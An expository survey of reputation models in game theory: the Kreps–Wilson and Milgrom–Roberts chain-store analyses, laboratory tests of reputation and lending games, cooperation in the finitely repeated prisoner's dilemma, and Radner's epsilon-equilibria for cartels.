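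The number of towns that a chance δ of a tough type fails to protect is the number of times δ can be doubled without exceeding 1, so it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. It is 3 for a chance of one in ten, 9 for one in a thousand, 19 for one in a million and 29 for one in a billion. Over 1,000 towns, a chance of one in a billion raises the ordinary store's total from 2,000 to 4,913. As the game gets longer, the store's average per town approaches 5 for any positive δ but stays at 2 when δ is zero, a jump that Kreps and Wilson point out.

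A short game is much less sensitive to a small chance of a tough type. With 20 towns and a chance below about one in 1,050,000, even the first entrant enters, and an ordinary store can expect no more than the 40 it gets in Selten's solution. Whether a chance is small enough to ignore therefore depends on the number of towns. Rounding one in a million down to zero causes hardly any error over 20 towns but a very large one over 200.

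### Beliefs after a surprise

Subgame perfection is too weak for this game, because no subgame can start at a point where the entrant does not know which kind of store it faces. Kreps and Wilson instead use sequential equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which each choice is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

The small chance of a tough store also removes much of the trouble that surprises caused for backward induction. In Ben-Porath's analysis, Bayes' rule did not determine what player 2 should believe after an unexpected move. Here entrants can explain a fight, because they know from the start that the store may be tough. Only two surprises remain. One is a fight by a store that has already accommodated, which entrants ignore. The other is accommodation in an early town, where both kinds of store should have fought. Kreps and Wilson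 have entrants conclude that such a store is ordinary. Entrants could be somewhat less certain of this without upsetting the equilibrium, but if accommodating did not change their beliefs at all, an ordinary store would prefer to accommodate and entrants would no longer be deterred.

Other sequential equilibria exist if entrants may treat a fight as evidence of weakness. Suppose two towns remain and the store is tough with probability 2/3. In one equilibrium, the first entrant comes in, both kinds of store accommodate, and the last entrant stays out as a result. Neither kind fights because the last entrant would then lower its estimate of the probability that the store is tough to 1/4. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that fighting never give a store a worse reputation than accommodating. The course of play is then unique, except at a few borderline values of the initial probability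 that the store is tough. This requirement seems mild, but it is another assumption about how people interpret unexpected behaviour.

Deterrence also depends on the store's patience. If the store values each town's payoff at more than 2/3 of the previous town's, the pattern of entry thresholds is unchanged. If it values the next town's payoff at less than 2/5 of the present one's, an ordinary store gives in to the first entrant, and entrants stay out only when the store's reputation is above 1/2. The minimum chance of a further town in the endless game was also 2/5.

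Kreps and Wilson also consider a version in which the store and the entrant choose at the same time in each town. An ordinary store then does better by accommodating whatever the entrant does, so if the store is known to be ordinary, every Nash equilibrium, subgame-perfect or not, has entry and accommodation throughout. With a small chance that the store is tough, early entrants stay out almost exactly as before. That small chance can therefore sustain behaviour that no Nash equilibrium of the original game allows, as well as make credible a threat that subgame perfection had ruled out. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would require the first of these effects.

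### When the rival has a reputation too

So far the entrants' payoffs have been common knowledge, and it makes no difference whether the store faces 20 competitors or one competitor 20 times. This changes if a single recurring rival might also be tough, meaning that it would enter even if the store were certain to fight. An ordinary rival then has a reason to keep entering and endure some price wars, in the hope that the store gives in. Each side keeps fighting while expecting the other to give in, and the longer it holds out, the more likely the other side thinks it is to be tough.

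Kreps and Wilson solve a continuous-time version of this contest. With Selten's payoffs, the two sides are evenly matched when the rival's reputation equals the store's raised to the power 2/3, so a store with a reputation of 0.001 is matched by a rival with a reputation of 0.01. At that point an ordinary store expects no more than it would get by accommodating throughout. If the rival's reputation is 0.005, the store keeps half of the gain it would have had against a rival known to be ordinary. A one-in-a-thousand doubt about the store therefore has a large effect only if nobody has a comparable doubt about the rival. The contest largely disappears when the store faces a new entrant in each town, because an entrant who plays once has little to gain from seeming tough.

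### Milgrom and Roberts's version

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result in a companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982). In their model, entrants suspect that the store may be following a simple rule, either always to fight entry or never to fight it. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that an entrant might think so because a firm's decisions come from a group of people and need not maximize anything, because the store may have committed itself in advance, or because the towns may be part of a larger game that the entrant cannot see.

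In their model, ordinary stores also differ in how much a fight costs them, and entrants differ in how good their alternatives are. Each firm knows only its own figure. Nobody has to randomize, so the model avoids one of the other model's less believable features, a manager who fights with probability 0.26. Instead, an ordinary store fights if its cost of fighting is below a cut-off that depends on how many towns are left. The cut-off falls as the end approaches, until in the last town no ordinary store fights. To an entrant, who cannot see the store's costs, this looks much like randomizing. The model also has a single sequential equilibrium without any extra condition on how entrants interpret a fight.

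Milgrom and Roberts calculate the most entries a store can face if it fights every one. They scale each entrant's payoffs so that being fought is worth 0 and sharing the market is worth 1. The limit is log((1 + δ)/δ) / log(1/(1 − β)), where δ is the chance of a tough type and β is the lowest value any entrant places on staying out. For β = 0.75, the limit is 4 entries when δ is one in a thousand, 9 when it is one in a million and 14 when it is one in a billion. In Selten's game staying out is worth 1/2, so the limit for a chance of one in a thousand is 9, the same number the doubling argument gives.

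In a game of fixed length, an ordinary store's behaviour approaches Selten's solution as the probability δ that the store is tough shrinks towards zero. With two towns left and Selten's payoffs, an ordinary store fights the first entrant with probability δ/(1 − δ), which also shrinks towards zero. But if a fight does occur, the last entrant stays out with probability 2/3 however small δ is, whereas in Selten's solution it always enters.

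Deterrence can even survive when everyone knows that the store is ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts prove this with a two-town example, which works with Selten's payoffs if the probabilities are adjusted. There are three possible states:

| State | Probability | Store | What the last entrant knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | Tough | Cannot tell A from B |
| B | 3/8 | Ordinary | Cannot tell A from B |
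| C | 1/8 | Ordinary | Knows that the state is C |

The first entrant always knows the state, but an ordinary store cannot tell B from C. In state C, both entrants know that the store is ordinary. The store, however, thinks it 75% likely that the state is B, in which case the last entrant is unsure of the store's type and a fight will keep it out. The store's expected payoff from fighting is therefore 0 + 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25, against 4 for accommodating. Because the store is uncertain about what the last entrant knows, it would fight the first entrant, so the first entrant stays out even though it knows that the store is ordinary.

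### Laboratory tests

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain-store game over eight periods with a series of different entrants. In some sessions, the experimenters made some stores tough by giving them payoffs under which fighting was the best choice. Ordinary stores often fought all early entrants even in the sessions without tough stores, so the complete unravelling that Selten derived did not appear in either kind of session.

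This supports reputation building better than it supports Kreps and Wilson's particular equilibrium. In their solution, entrants stay out of every town where an ordinary store would be certain to fight, so a run of early entries that all meet a fight should hardly ever occur. Jung and colleagues rejected several of the model's predictions and also found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) add that the experiment simplified the players' choices so severely that we can infer little about real markets from its results.

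A related lending game has had closer study. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, let a borrower face eight lenders in turn. Each lender could lend or refuse, and a borrower who got the loan could repay or renege. Repaying corresponds to fighting, as something costly now that may influence the next lender. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, a doctoral thesis that reanalyses the data, gives the payoffs for one of the designs:

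| What happens in the round | Lender gets | Ordinary borrower gets |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, borrower repays | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, borrower reneges | −100 | 150 |

In this design the experimenters gave a third of the borrowers payoffs that made repaying the best choice, and told everyone the proportion. Lending is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, so 11/14 replaces 1/2 in the thresholds. By the same reasoning as in the chain-store game, ordinary borrowers should always repay in the first three rounds and start to renege occasionally in the fourth.

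After many repetitions of the game, people behaved roughly as predicted, but ordinary borrowers repaid more often and for longer than the theory implies. Camerer and Weigelt explained the difference by a "homemade" prior, lenders' own belief that about 17% of the supposedly ordinary borrowers would act like the ones who prefer to repay. This belief raises the effective share of borrowers who prefer to repay from 0.33 to about 0.44 and moves the first predicted reneging from round 4 to round 5. Sessions with an announced share of 10% gave nearly the same estimate of the prior, as did sessions in which the experimenters had planted no such borrowers. The agreement is striking, though each estimate rests mainly on the first round in which many borrowers reneged.

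Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, then put the theory through a harder test. They repeated one of the earlier designs, with six rounds and a single lender throughout, and got similar behaviour. Next they lowered the ordinary borrower's payoff from reneging. In equilibrium, this should make lenders lend less without changing borrowers' behaviour, because a lender who randomizes does so at the rate that keeps the borrower indifferent between repaying and reneging. With the original payoffs, repaying gives up 90 now, and a loan in the next round is worth 140 more than a refusal, so the lender must lend with probability 90/140, or 64%. If reneging paid 100 instead of 150, the rate would fall to 40/90, or 44%.

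Oddly, the theory implies that people should lend less to someone who has less reason to cheat. Neral and Ochs found that people systematically did the opposite, which no homemade prior of the kind proposed could explain. The same problem applies to the chain-store game, where the entrant's two-thirds probability of staying out also comes from the other player's payoffs.

Schmidt re-estimated the homemade priors from all rounds except the first third of each session, because people were still learning then. The estimates allow for some moves being random.

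| Sessions | Homemade prior | Moves made at random |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no planted repayers | 20% | 25% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% planted | 19% | 14% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% planted | 7% | 14% |
| Neral and Ochs, original payoffs | 6% | 1% |
| Neral and Ochs, lower payoff from reneging | 30% | 5% |

The homemade prior, a belief that people bring to the laboratory, should not jump from 6% to 30% because one payoff has changed, so it seems to be absorbing some other error in the theory. Still, in the sessions with no planted repayers, a model without such a prior fitted the data worse than assuming that players tossed a coin for every move. Lenders may also have been right to suspect that some borrowers would always repay, since the fit improved further when Schmidt assumed that a fifth of these borrowers behaved like committed repayers.

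Some lenders also lent again after a default, which never happens in the equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputations easy to destroy, and that this is partly why reputations are so valuable in their model. Schmidt tried a model in which a reputation can survive a default, because everyone believes that any move may be an accident. With the error rate and prior that best fit the sessions with 33% planted, a default in round 1 cuts the borrower's reputation from 0.44 to about 0.26, and the next lender still intends to lend 29% of the time. But statistical tests rejected this model, even with a homemade prior, in 11 of 15 individual experiments, while they rejected the equilibrium without accidents, also with a homemade prior, in only four.

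## How a small chance of a reciprocating type sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

If the players have no doubt about each other's types, the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative Nash equilibrium, so overturning backward induction with a small doubt is harder here than in Selten's game. A small suspicion that the other player reciprocates can sustain cooperation. The usual example of a reciprocating strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

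### A bet on tit-for-tat

Suppose that the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise defects in every round. A player can defect throughout, or can cooperate until the opponent defects, defect from then on, and defect in the last round in any case. Over N rounds the two plans earn the following totals:

| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + (N − 1) = N + 4 | N |
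| Cooperate until the other defects or the last round comes | 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2 | N − 1 |

The cooperative plan risks 1 point for the chance of gaining 2N − 2, so it is better when q is above 1/(2N − 1). This threshold is 1/19 over ten rounds and 1/199 over a hundred. The risk stays at 1 point however long the game is, because a single round exposes an opponent who always defects.

When q is below 1/2, the player can do even better against this opponent by defecting in round 1. If the opponent also defects, it is the type that always defects, and the player has lost nothing. An opponent who cooperates must be playing tit-for-tat, so the player cooperates in round 2, scoring 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two can cooperate from round 3. Over ten rounds this plan earns 31 against tit-for-tat, only 1 less than the cooperative plan, and it is better than constant defection for any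 positive q.

Rasmusen (2006), in *Overheads for Parts of Sections 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 6.4, 6.5*, gives a version in which this trick fails because the unusual opponent plays the grim strategy and never forgives a defection. The game has 10,001 rounds, and the opponent is grim with probability 0.01 and otherwise always defects. With the payoffs used here, the cooperative plan earns about 10,200 points on average and constant defection about 10,001, so cooperating at first is better even though the opponent is 99% likely to defect every time.

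But a rational opponent does badly by always defecting against someone who starts by cooperating. Over ten rounds, constant defection earns the opponent only 14 points, while cooperating for eight rounds and defecting in the last two earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. So a rational opponent would imitate the unusual type for most of the game, and the 1/19 calculation, which assumes the worst about the opponent, is too pessimistic about cooperation. However, if the opponent is going to defect in round 9, the player would like to defect in round 8. An equilibrium analysis has to show what stops this reasoning from continuing back to round 1, which the 1/19 calculation does not do.

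### Eight steps to a bound on defection

The two pairs of economists who had solved the chain-store game worked together on this problem in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). They call the players Row and Column. Column is rational, and everyone knows it. Row is rational with the standard payoffs, except for a small probability δ that Row can only play tit-for-tat. They chose tit-for-tat partly because it is simple and had just won a tournament of strategies run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

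They prove that every sequential equilibrium must have certain features, without working out the equilibrium move by move. The steps are easier to follow if we count only surplus, the points a player earns beyond the 1 per round from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then gives 2 each, defecting on a cooperator gives 4, and cooperating with a defector gives −1. As in the chain-store game, n is the number of rounds left and p is the reputation, here Row's reputation for being the tit-for-tat type.

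1. If it becomes common knowledge that Row is ordinary, both players defect from then on and earn no further surplus. This is the usual backward induction.
2. If Column defects, an ordinary Row defects in the next round. Tit-for-tat would do the same, so cooperating would give Row away. By step 1 that would earn nothing later, and it would also lose points now.
3. If Column has just cooperated, Column can expect a surplus of at least 2pn − 1. Column can get this by cooperating until Row defects and defecting ever after. Against tit-for-tat that earns 2n, and against an ordinary Row the worst outcome is one exploited round.
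4. If Column has just defected, Column can still expect at least 2p(n − 1) − 2. Both kinds of Row will now defect. Column can cooperate anyway, lose 1, and be in the position of step 3 with one round fewer and the same p.
5. An ordinary Row can expect at least 2p(n − 1) − 7. Column does no worse if an ordinary Row simply plays tit-for-tat, so Column's minimum from step 4 still holds. A tit-for-tat player never ends up more than 5 points behind the opponent, since it answers each defection at the next chance. Subtracting 5 from Column's minimum gives Row's.
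6. When more than 6/p + 2 rounds are left, an ordinary Row plays exactly as tit-for-tat would. The only doubtful case is a round after Column has cooperated. Defecting then earns Row at most 4 now and, by step 1, nothing later. Cooperating earns at least −1 now and, by step 5, at least 2p(n − 2) − 7 later. The second total is larger when n is above 6/p + 2.
7. Column could still defect early, but this is expensive. Defecting once and then making up with tit-for-tat earns 5 + 0 over two rounds, where cooperation would have earned 3 + 3. Each early defection costs Column at least 1 point, and Column would not accept more of these losses than steady cooperation could save. Row answers each one with one defection. Adding up the possible early defections, Row's replies and the final stretch of the game gives a limit of 32/δ + 10 rounds in which anyone defects.
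8. Some equilibria are worse for both players than another sequential equilibrium. If one sets these aside, nobody defects on the path of play while more than 6/δ + 3 rounds are left. An equilibrium with an earlier defection could be improved by leaving the defection out and continuing as if it had not happened.

Step 6 is the main step of the proof. Until the last 6/δ + 2 rounds, both types of Row behave identically, so Column learns nothing and Row's reputation stays at δ. Row can sustain cooperation without improving this reputation, because an early defection would reveal Row's type and end cooperation for good.

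| Dose (δ) | Rounds left below which Row may stop imitating tit-for-tat (step 6) | Most rounds with any defection, in any sequential equilibrium (step 7) | Final rounds in which defection is possible, in the better equilibria (step 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 | 330 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 602 | 3,210 | 603 |

None of these limits depends on N. If the chance of a reciprocating type is 0.01, a game of 10,000 rounds must have at least 6,790 rounds of mutual cooperation in every sequential equilibrium, whereas without that chance it has none. The change is at least as abrupt as in the chain-store game, and it affects both players. Column cooperates despite knowing that Row is probably ordinary and will probably defect near the end.

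### What the theorem establishes for ten rounds

*Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) calls this theory the most prominent justification for the cooperation that people show in finitely repeated games. Experimenters often use games of about ten rounds, but the theorem implies almost nothing about games that short. Step 6 applies to the first of ten rounds only if 6/δ + 2 is below 10, which requires δ to be above 3/4. The limit in step 7 is 42 rounds even when δ is 1. When δ is 0.1, players could defect in every round of a ten-round game without contradicting any of the eight steps. Rasmusen makes the same point with a limit of 2,500 rounds, which guarantees 7,500 rounds of cooperation in a game of 10,000 rounds but none in a game of 2,500.

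A small chance of a reciprocating type may still have an effect in short games, because the limits, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, are not tight. They illustrate this with the extreme case of a Row who is certain to play tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used here, step 8 then allows defection in the last nine rounds, although Column's best plan is to defect only in the last one. The proof is imprecise because it repeatedly relies on worst-case assumptions. Step 6, for example, compares the highest payoff that could follow a defection with the lowest that could follow cooperation.

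Even without the theorem, we can show that an ordinary Row must sometimes cooperate in round 1 of a ten-round game if Column sees any chance that Row is playing tit-for-tat. If an ordinary Row always defected in round 1, a cooperative move there would convince Column that Row was playing tit-for-tat, and Column would then cooperate until the last round. An ordinary Row could therefore earn a total of 29 or 30 points, depending on Column's move in round 1, by cooperating in round 1 and exploiting Column in round 9. Defecting from the start would earn at most 14.

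How often the players cooperate depends on the probability of the reciprocating type and the length of the game. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, recall a standard result that in a game of fixed length, equilibrium payoffs approach those of constant defection as this probability shrinks to zero. If the probability is fixed and the game gets longer, the players cooperate in nearly all rounds. Whether a ten-round game with a probability of 0.1 is closer to the first case or the second depends on the exact equilibrium, which is hard to find when both players move at once.

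Suppose that three rounds remain, both players have cooperated so far, and Column thinks there is a 50% chance that Row is playing tit-for-tat. Column will defect in the last round, so an ordinary Row will defect in the round before it. If Row is sure to cooperate now, Column can expect 7.5 points from cooperating twice and then defecting, but 8 from defecting now, cooperating in the next round so that tit-for-tat will cooperate again, and defecting in the last. Column is therefore tempted to stop cooperating before an ordinary Row does, and Row has to allow for this in deciding how long to imitate tit-for-tat. The chain-store game has no such temptation on both sides, because each entrant makes only one decision.

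### Ten rounds with the players moving in turn

The difficulty disappears if the players take turns within each round. Cox and colleagues solve a ten-round game in which the second mover sees the first mover's choice before responding. Only the second mover might be a tit-for-tat type, who copies that choice. The first mover can no longer exploit a cooperative partner, because the second mover can respond to a defection in the same round.

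In the last round, an ordinary second mover defects. The first mover gets 3p on average by cooperating, where p is the second mover's reputation (the probability of being the reciprocating type), and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 1/3. With two rounds left, an ordinary second mover whose reputation is below 1/3 returns cooperation just often enough that doing so raises its reputation to 1/3. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a cooperative response is then 3p. The first mover again needs this chance to be at least 1/3, so the threshold for p is 1/9. Each further round multiplies the threshold by 1/3, which makes it (1/3)ⁿ with n rounds left, or 1 in 59,049 at the start of ten rounds. These figures assume payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With the payoffs that Cox and colleagues used, the multiplier was 4/7 and the threshold at the start of ten rounds was about 0.004.

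The course of play for a dose of 0.1 is as follows, assuming in each row that both players have cooperated in every earlier round:

| Round | Second mover's reputation | Chance that the first mover cooperates | Chance that an ordinary second mover returns cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first mover trusts with 50% probability in the last two rounds, which keeps an ordinary second mover indifferent between defecting and cooperating. Defecting gains the second mover 2 immediately, while cooperating gives a 50% chance of being trusted once more, which is worth 4.

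So players are certain to cooperate in seven of the ten rounds at a dose of 0.1, five at 0.01 and three at 0.001. Dividing the dose by ten removes about two of these rounds, the same logarithmic pattern as in the entry game. In the 1982 theorem, the same division adds 540 rounds to the limit in step 6. Much of that difference probably comes from the method of proof, but the turn-taking game isn't enough to establish this because it removes one of the two temptations.

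The same arithmetic applies to the centipede game. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that players there keep moving on until near the end if each has a small chance of being a type that always does. In Rosenthal's ten-node game, doubt about one player is enough. Moving on still loses player 1 a point if player 2 then stops and gains 2 if player 2 moves on, so the threshold again falls by a factor of three for each decision player 2 has left. Player 2 has five decisions left at node 1, so player 1 moves on there if the chance that player 2 always moves on is above 1 in 243.

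### Cooperation between players who know that both are rational

In the model so far, Column is truly unsure about Row. Kreps and colleagues go on to show that cooperation can survive when Column is not, as long as Row does not know this. They use three possible states, in the manner of Milgrom and Roberts's example with two entrants:

| State | Row | What Column knows | What Row knows |
|---|---|---|---|
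| A | Plays tit-for-tat | Cannot tell A from B | Knows that the state is A |
| B | Ordinary | Cannot tell A from B | Cannot tell B from C |
| C | Ordinary | Knows that the state is C | Cannot tell B from C |

State C is by far the most likely. Suppose, for example, that A has probability 1%, B 9% and C 90%. In state C both players are rational and both know that both are. But Row thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that the state is B, in which case Column gives tit-for-tat a probability of 10%. If the game is long enough, that chance makes it worthwhile for Row to imitate tit-for-tat.

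Column knows that Row is an ordinary player imitating tit-for-tat, but has good reason to act as if uncertain. If Column defected at a point where an uncertain Column would have cooperated, Row would realize that the state was C. It would then be common knowledge that Row was ordinary, and both would defect for the rest of the game. Column gets 3 points a round while both cooperate, but only 1 when both defect.

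A fourth state, D, extends the argument. In D, Row is ordinary and knows that Column knows it, but Column cannot tell C from D. Column therefore thinks that Row may still be hoping to deceive, and plays along for the reason just given. Row knows that Column is not deceived but will respond as if it were, so Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat. One can keep adding states, each with another layer of knowledge. Kreps and colleagues conclude that cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Row is not playing tit-for-tat.

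These examples suggest that the chain of knowledge behind Aumann's theorem is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Ordinary evidence could easily convince two people that both are rational, and perhaps that each knows the other is, but it is hard to think of evidence that would establish every further layer. The result does require a longer game, because each extra layer needs its own doubt, and each doubt has to be large enough to make the risk worth taking. Kreps and colleagues state that their qualitative results carry over to these cases, but they give no new limits on the number of rounds with defection, so we cannot tell from the examples how long a game with four or ten states would have to be.

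Backward induction requires common knowledge of which round is last, as well as common knowledge of rationality. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* studies games in which the number of rounds, N, is not quite common knowledge. A very small departure from common knowledge of N is enough to make cooperation possible in a Nash equilibrium, even without behavioural types.

### Doubt about payoffs instead of strategies

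Tit-for-tat is arguably an odd strategy to suspect a rational person of following. In the chain-store game, a tough store could simply be one that gains from each fight. Changing the payoffs of each round can't explain tit-for-tat in the same way, because a player who adds up payoffs round by round has no reason to care about copying the other player's last move. Kreps and colleagues mention that Row could instead have unusual payoffs for the whole game that make tit-for-tat the best strategy. Their results still hold in that case, but such a player is almost as peculiar.

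The simplest changes to the payoffs of a single round have no effect. If Row might be someone who likes to cooperate whatever happens, Column's best reply to that type is to defect throughout, and an ordinary Row gains nothing by imitating it. Weinstein and Yildiz contrast this with tit-for-tat, whose cooperation is worth having because Column can lose it. (They also show that elaborate enough beliefs about stage payoffs can lead a rational player to follow tit-for-tat after all.)

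In their second model, Kreps and colleagues consider a more natural suspicion, that the other player enjoys mutual cooperation. Suppose such a player values it at 6 instead of 3. Defecting on a cooperator still earns only 5, so this player prefers to cooperate when the other does. But cooperating with a defector still earns 0, while defecting earns 1, so the player does not want to cooperate alone.

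If each player assigns a small probability to the other being someone who enjoys cooperation, there is a sequential equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Both treat any earlier defection as proof that the defector has standard payoffs, and they defect from then on. An ordinary player therefore imitates one who enjoys cooperation, much as Row imitated tit-for-tat. The end of the game is again complicated, and Kreps and colleagues leave out the details.

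If the doubt is about whether a player enjoys mutual cooperation, it must apply to both players. Suppose Row is known to have standard payoffs and only Column might enjoy mutual cooperation. Row will defect in the last round. Column then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, even if Column enjoys mutual cooperation, and so defects too. Because neither player can influence the last round, the same reasoning leads both to defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Kreps and colleagues report that no uncertainty about only one player's stage payoffs can prevent this, as long as the other player's standard payoffs are common knowledge. In the tit-for-tat model, doubt about Row was enough, because a tit-for-tat Row would cooperate even in the last round if Column had cooperated in the round before.

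Kreps and colleagues consider a further limitation more important. Even with doubt on both sides, constant defection remains an equilibrium of the second model, however long the game is. In a single round, two players who both enjoy mutual cooperation, and know this about each other, will both cooperate and get 6 if each expects cooperation, or both defect and get 1 if each expects defection. Neither gains by switching alone. No type in this model is therefore bound to start cooperating, and the requirement that Kreps and Wilson used to exclude odd beliefs in the chain-store game does not exclude constant defection here. Ruling it out would take an extra assumption about how the players coordinate, such as that they settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. In the first model, the tit-for-tat type cooperates in round 1 whatever anyone expects, so every sequential equilibrium includes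 cooperation once the game is long enough.

The size of the suspected change in payoffs matters as well as its probability, because a small enough change cannot sustain cooperation however likely it is. Suppose it is common knowledge that every payoff in a round is within a certain distance of the standard numbers. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if this distance is small enough, the only sequential equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round, however long the game is and whatever the players believe about payoffs within those limits. In the standard game, cooperating loses at least 1 point compared with defecting, so any distance below half a point is small enough. Backward induction would therefore still hold over a million rounds even if many players valued mutual cooperation at 3.4 instead of 3. By contrast, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a player follows tit-for-tat confines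 defection to about 32,000 of those rounds.

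## How players who nearly optimize escape the prediction

In the reputation models, everyone optimizes exactly, and cooperation depends on players suspecting that someone might be an unusual type. The economist Roy Radner instead assumed that all players have standard payoffs and know this about each other, but do not pursue very small gains. In a long game, this is enough to stop cooperation from unravelling.

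Radner (1980), in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*, studied firms that compete for a known number of periods. He replaced Nash equilibrium with epsilon-equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. When ε is zero, this is Nash equilibrium. The gain can be measured in several ways, and Radner used the average payoff per period over the whole game.

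The ordinary theory of competitive markets already relies on this idea. In *Is Behavioural Economics Doomed?*, Levine gives the example of a wheat trader who could always raise the price slightly by holding back some grain. The theory assumes that traders ignore this possibility because a few cents would not be worth the effort of working it out.

### Two points in a hundred rounds

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds and both follow the grim strategy. Each earns 300 points. A player who changes strategy alone does best by defecting only in round 100, which earns 302. Defecting from round 99 gains nothing, because 5 + 1 equals 3 + 3, and defecting any earlier loses points. A player can therefore gain at most 2 points, or 0.02 a round. If ε is 0.02 or more, steady cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium. Over N rounds the gain is 2/N a round, so for any positive ε, steady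 cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium if the game is long enough.

The usual induction cannot start, because players who ignore differences of 0.02 a round need not defect in round 100, and so have no reason to defect in round 99 either.

Cooperation also does fairly well against opponents who defect early. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, point to a calculation in a later paper by Radner that is easy to repeat with the payoffs used here. If the opponent follows the grim strategy up to some round and defects from then on, the best reply is to start defecting one round earlier. A player who follows the grim strategy to the end earns at most 3 points less than that, whichever round the opponent has picked. Defecting too early loses 2 points for each round too soon. Against an opponent who would have cooperated to the end, a player who defects from round 51 earns 204 points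 instead of a possible 302. A player who has no idea when the opponent will defect can therefore wait without losing much.

If the length of the game is fixed, a small enough ε restores the prediction that players always defect. In a 100-round game where nobody randomizes, constant defection is the only possible outcome when ε is below 0.01, because whoever cooperates last could gain at least 1 point, or an average of 0.01 per round, by defecting instead. The prediction therefore depends on whether ε shrinks faster than the game lengthens.

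A small tolerance can also have abrupt effects in single-round games. In *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) consider games with very many players and independent random payoffs. The chance that such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is about 63%. The chance that it has an epsilon-equilibrium in which nobody randomizes approaches 100% for any ε above zero.

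### Cartels, firms and time

Radner studied Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. A cartel restricts output to keep the price up, but each member is tempted to produce more than its share.

Vienneau (2013), in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*, summarizes the case that Radner used to compare industries of different sizes. The price depends on the average output per firm, as if each new firm brought its own customers. Suppose the price is 12 minus the average output, and production costs nothing. A cartel does best if each firm produces 6, which gives a price of 6 and a profit of 36 per firm. Suppose also that once any firm cheats, all firms play the equilibrium of the one-period game from then on. Cheating is then most profitable in the last period, when no punishment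 can follow. The last column shows how many periods the industry must last for that gain to average no more than 0.1 per period.

| Firms | Profit from keeping to the cartel | Best profit from cheating once | Gain | Periods needed if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 36 | 108.9 | 72.9 | 729 |
| 100 | 36 | 918.1 | 882.1 | 8,821 |

In a large industry, a single firm can multiply its output with little effect on the price, so the temptation to break the cartel agreement grows roughly in proportion to the number of firms. This explains both halves of Radner's result. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are epsilon-equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to perfect competition, with the price near cost.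 At any higher price, one firm could gain so much in a single period by raising its output that, even after later punishment, it would come out ahead by more than ε.

The first half of the result shows that a cartel is possible, but not when it will break down. Levine complains that epsilon-equilibrium makes too many predictions, not that they are wrong.

### The last round still pays 2

Levine points out that a player whose average loss stays within a given ε may constantly earn a little less than possible or occasionally earn a lot less. The cooperators in the 100-round game do the latter. They lose nothing for 99 rounds, then accept 3 points in round 100 when they could have 5. By then the other 99 rounds are over, and it is hard to see why a player should divide the 2-point gain from defecting by 100.

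Benoît and Krishna (1996) add in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that a tolerance for average losses allows a very large total loss in a long game. A player who tolerates an average loss of 0.02 points a round would forgo up to 200 points over 10,000 rounds.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, make the objection precise for players who discount the future. If a point next round is worth 0.95 of a point now, the 2 points available in round 100 are worth only about 0.012 at the start, so cooperation passes the test when all gains are valued at the start, which they call the ex ante measure. Their alternative, the contemporaneous epsilon-equilibrium, requires that after every possible history, no player could gain more than ε, valued at that moment, by changing strategy from then on.

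This makes a great difference in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates in the last round gives up at least 1 point. If ε is below 1 and nobody randomizes, both players must therefore defect in that round, whatever happened earlier. The induction then runs back to round 1 as usual, so both players defect in every round, however many rounds there are.

A tolerance of 2 points permits the grim strategy in a game of any length. With a tolerance between 1 and 2, players can still cooperate for the first 98 rounds if they take turns defecting in the last two. Player 2 defects in round 99 while player 1 cooperates, and they swap roles in round 100. Each earns 299 points, and neither can gain more than 1 by abandoning the plan, provided that any earlier departure leads to permanent defection.

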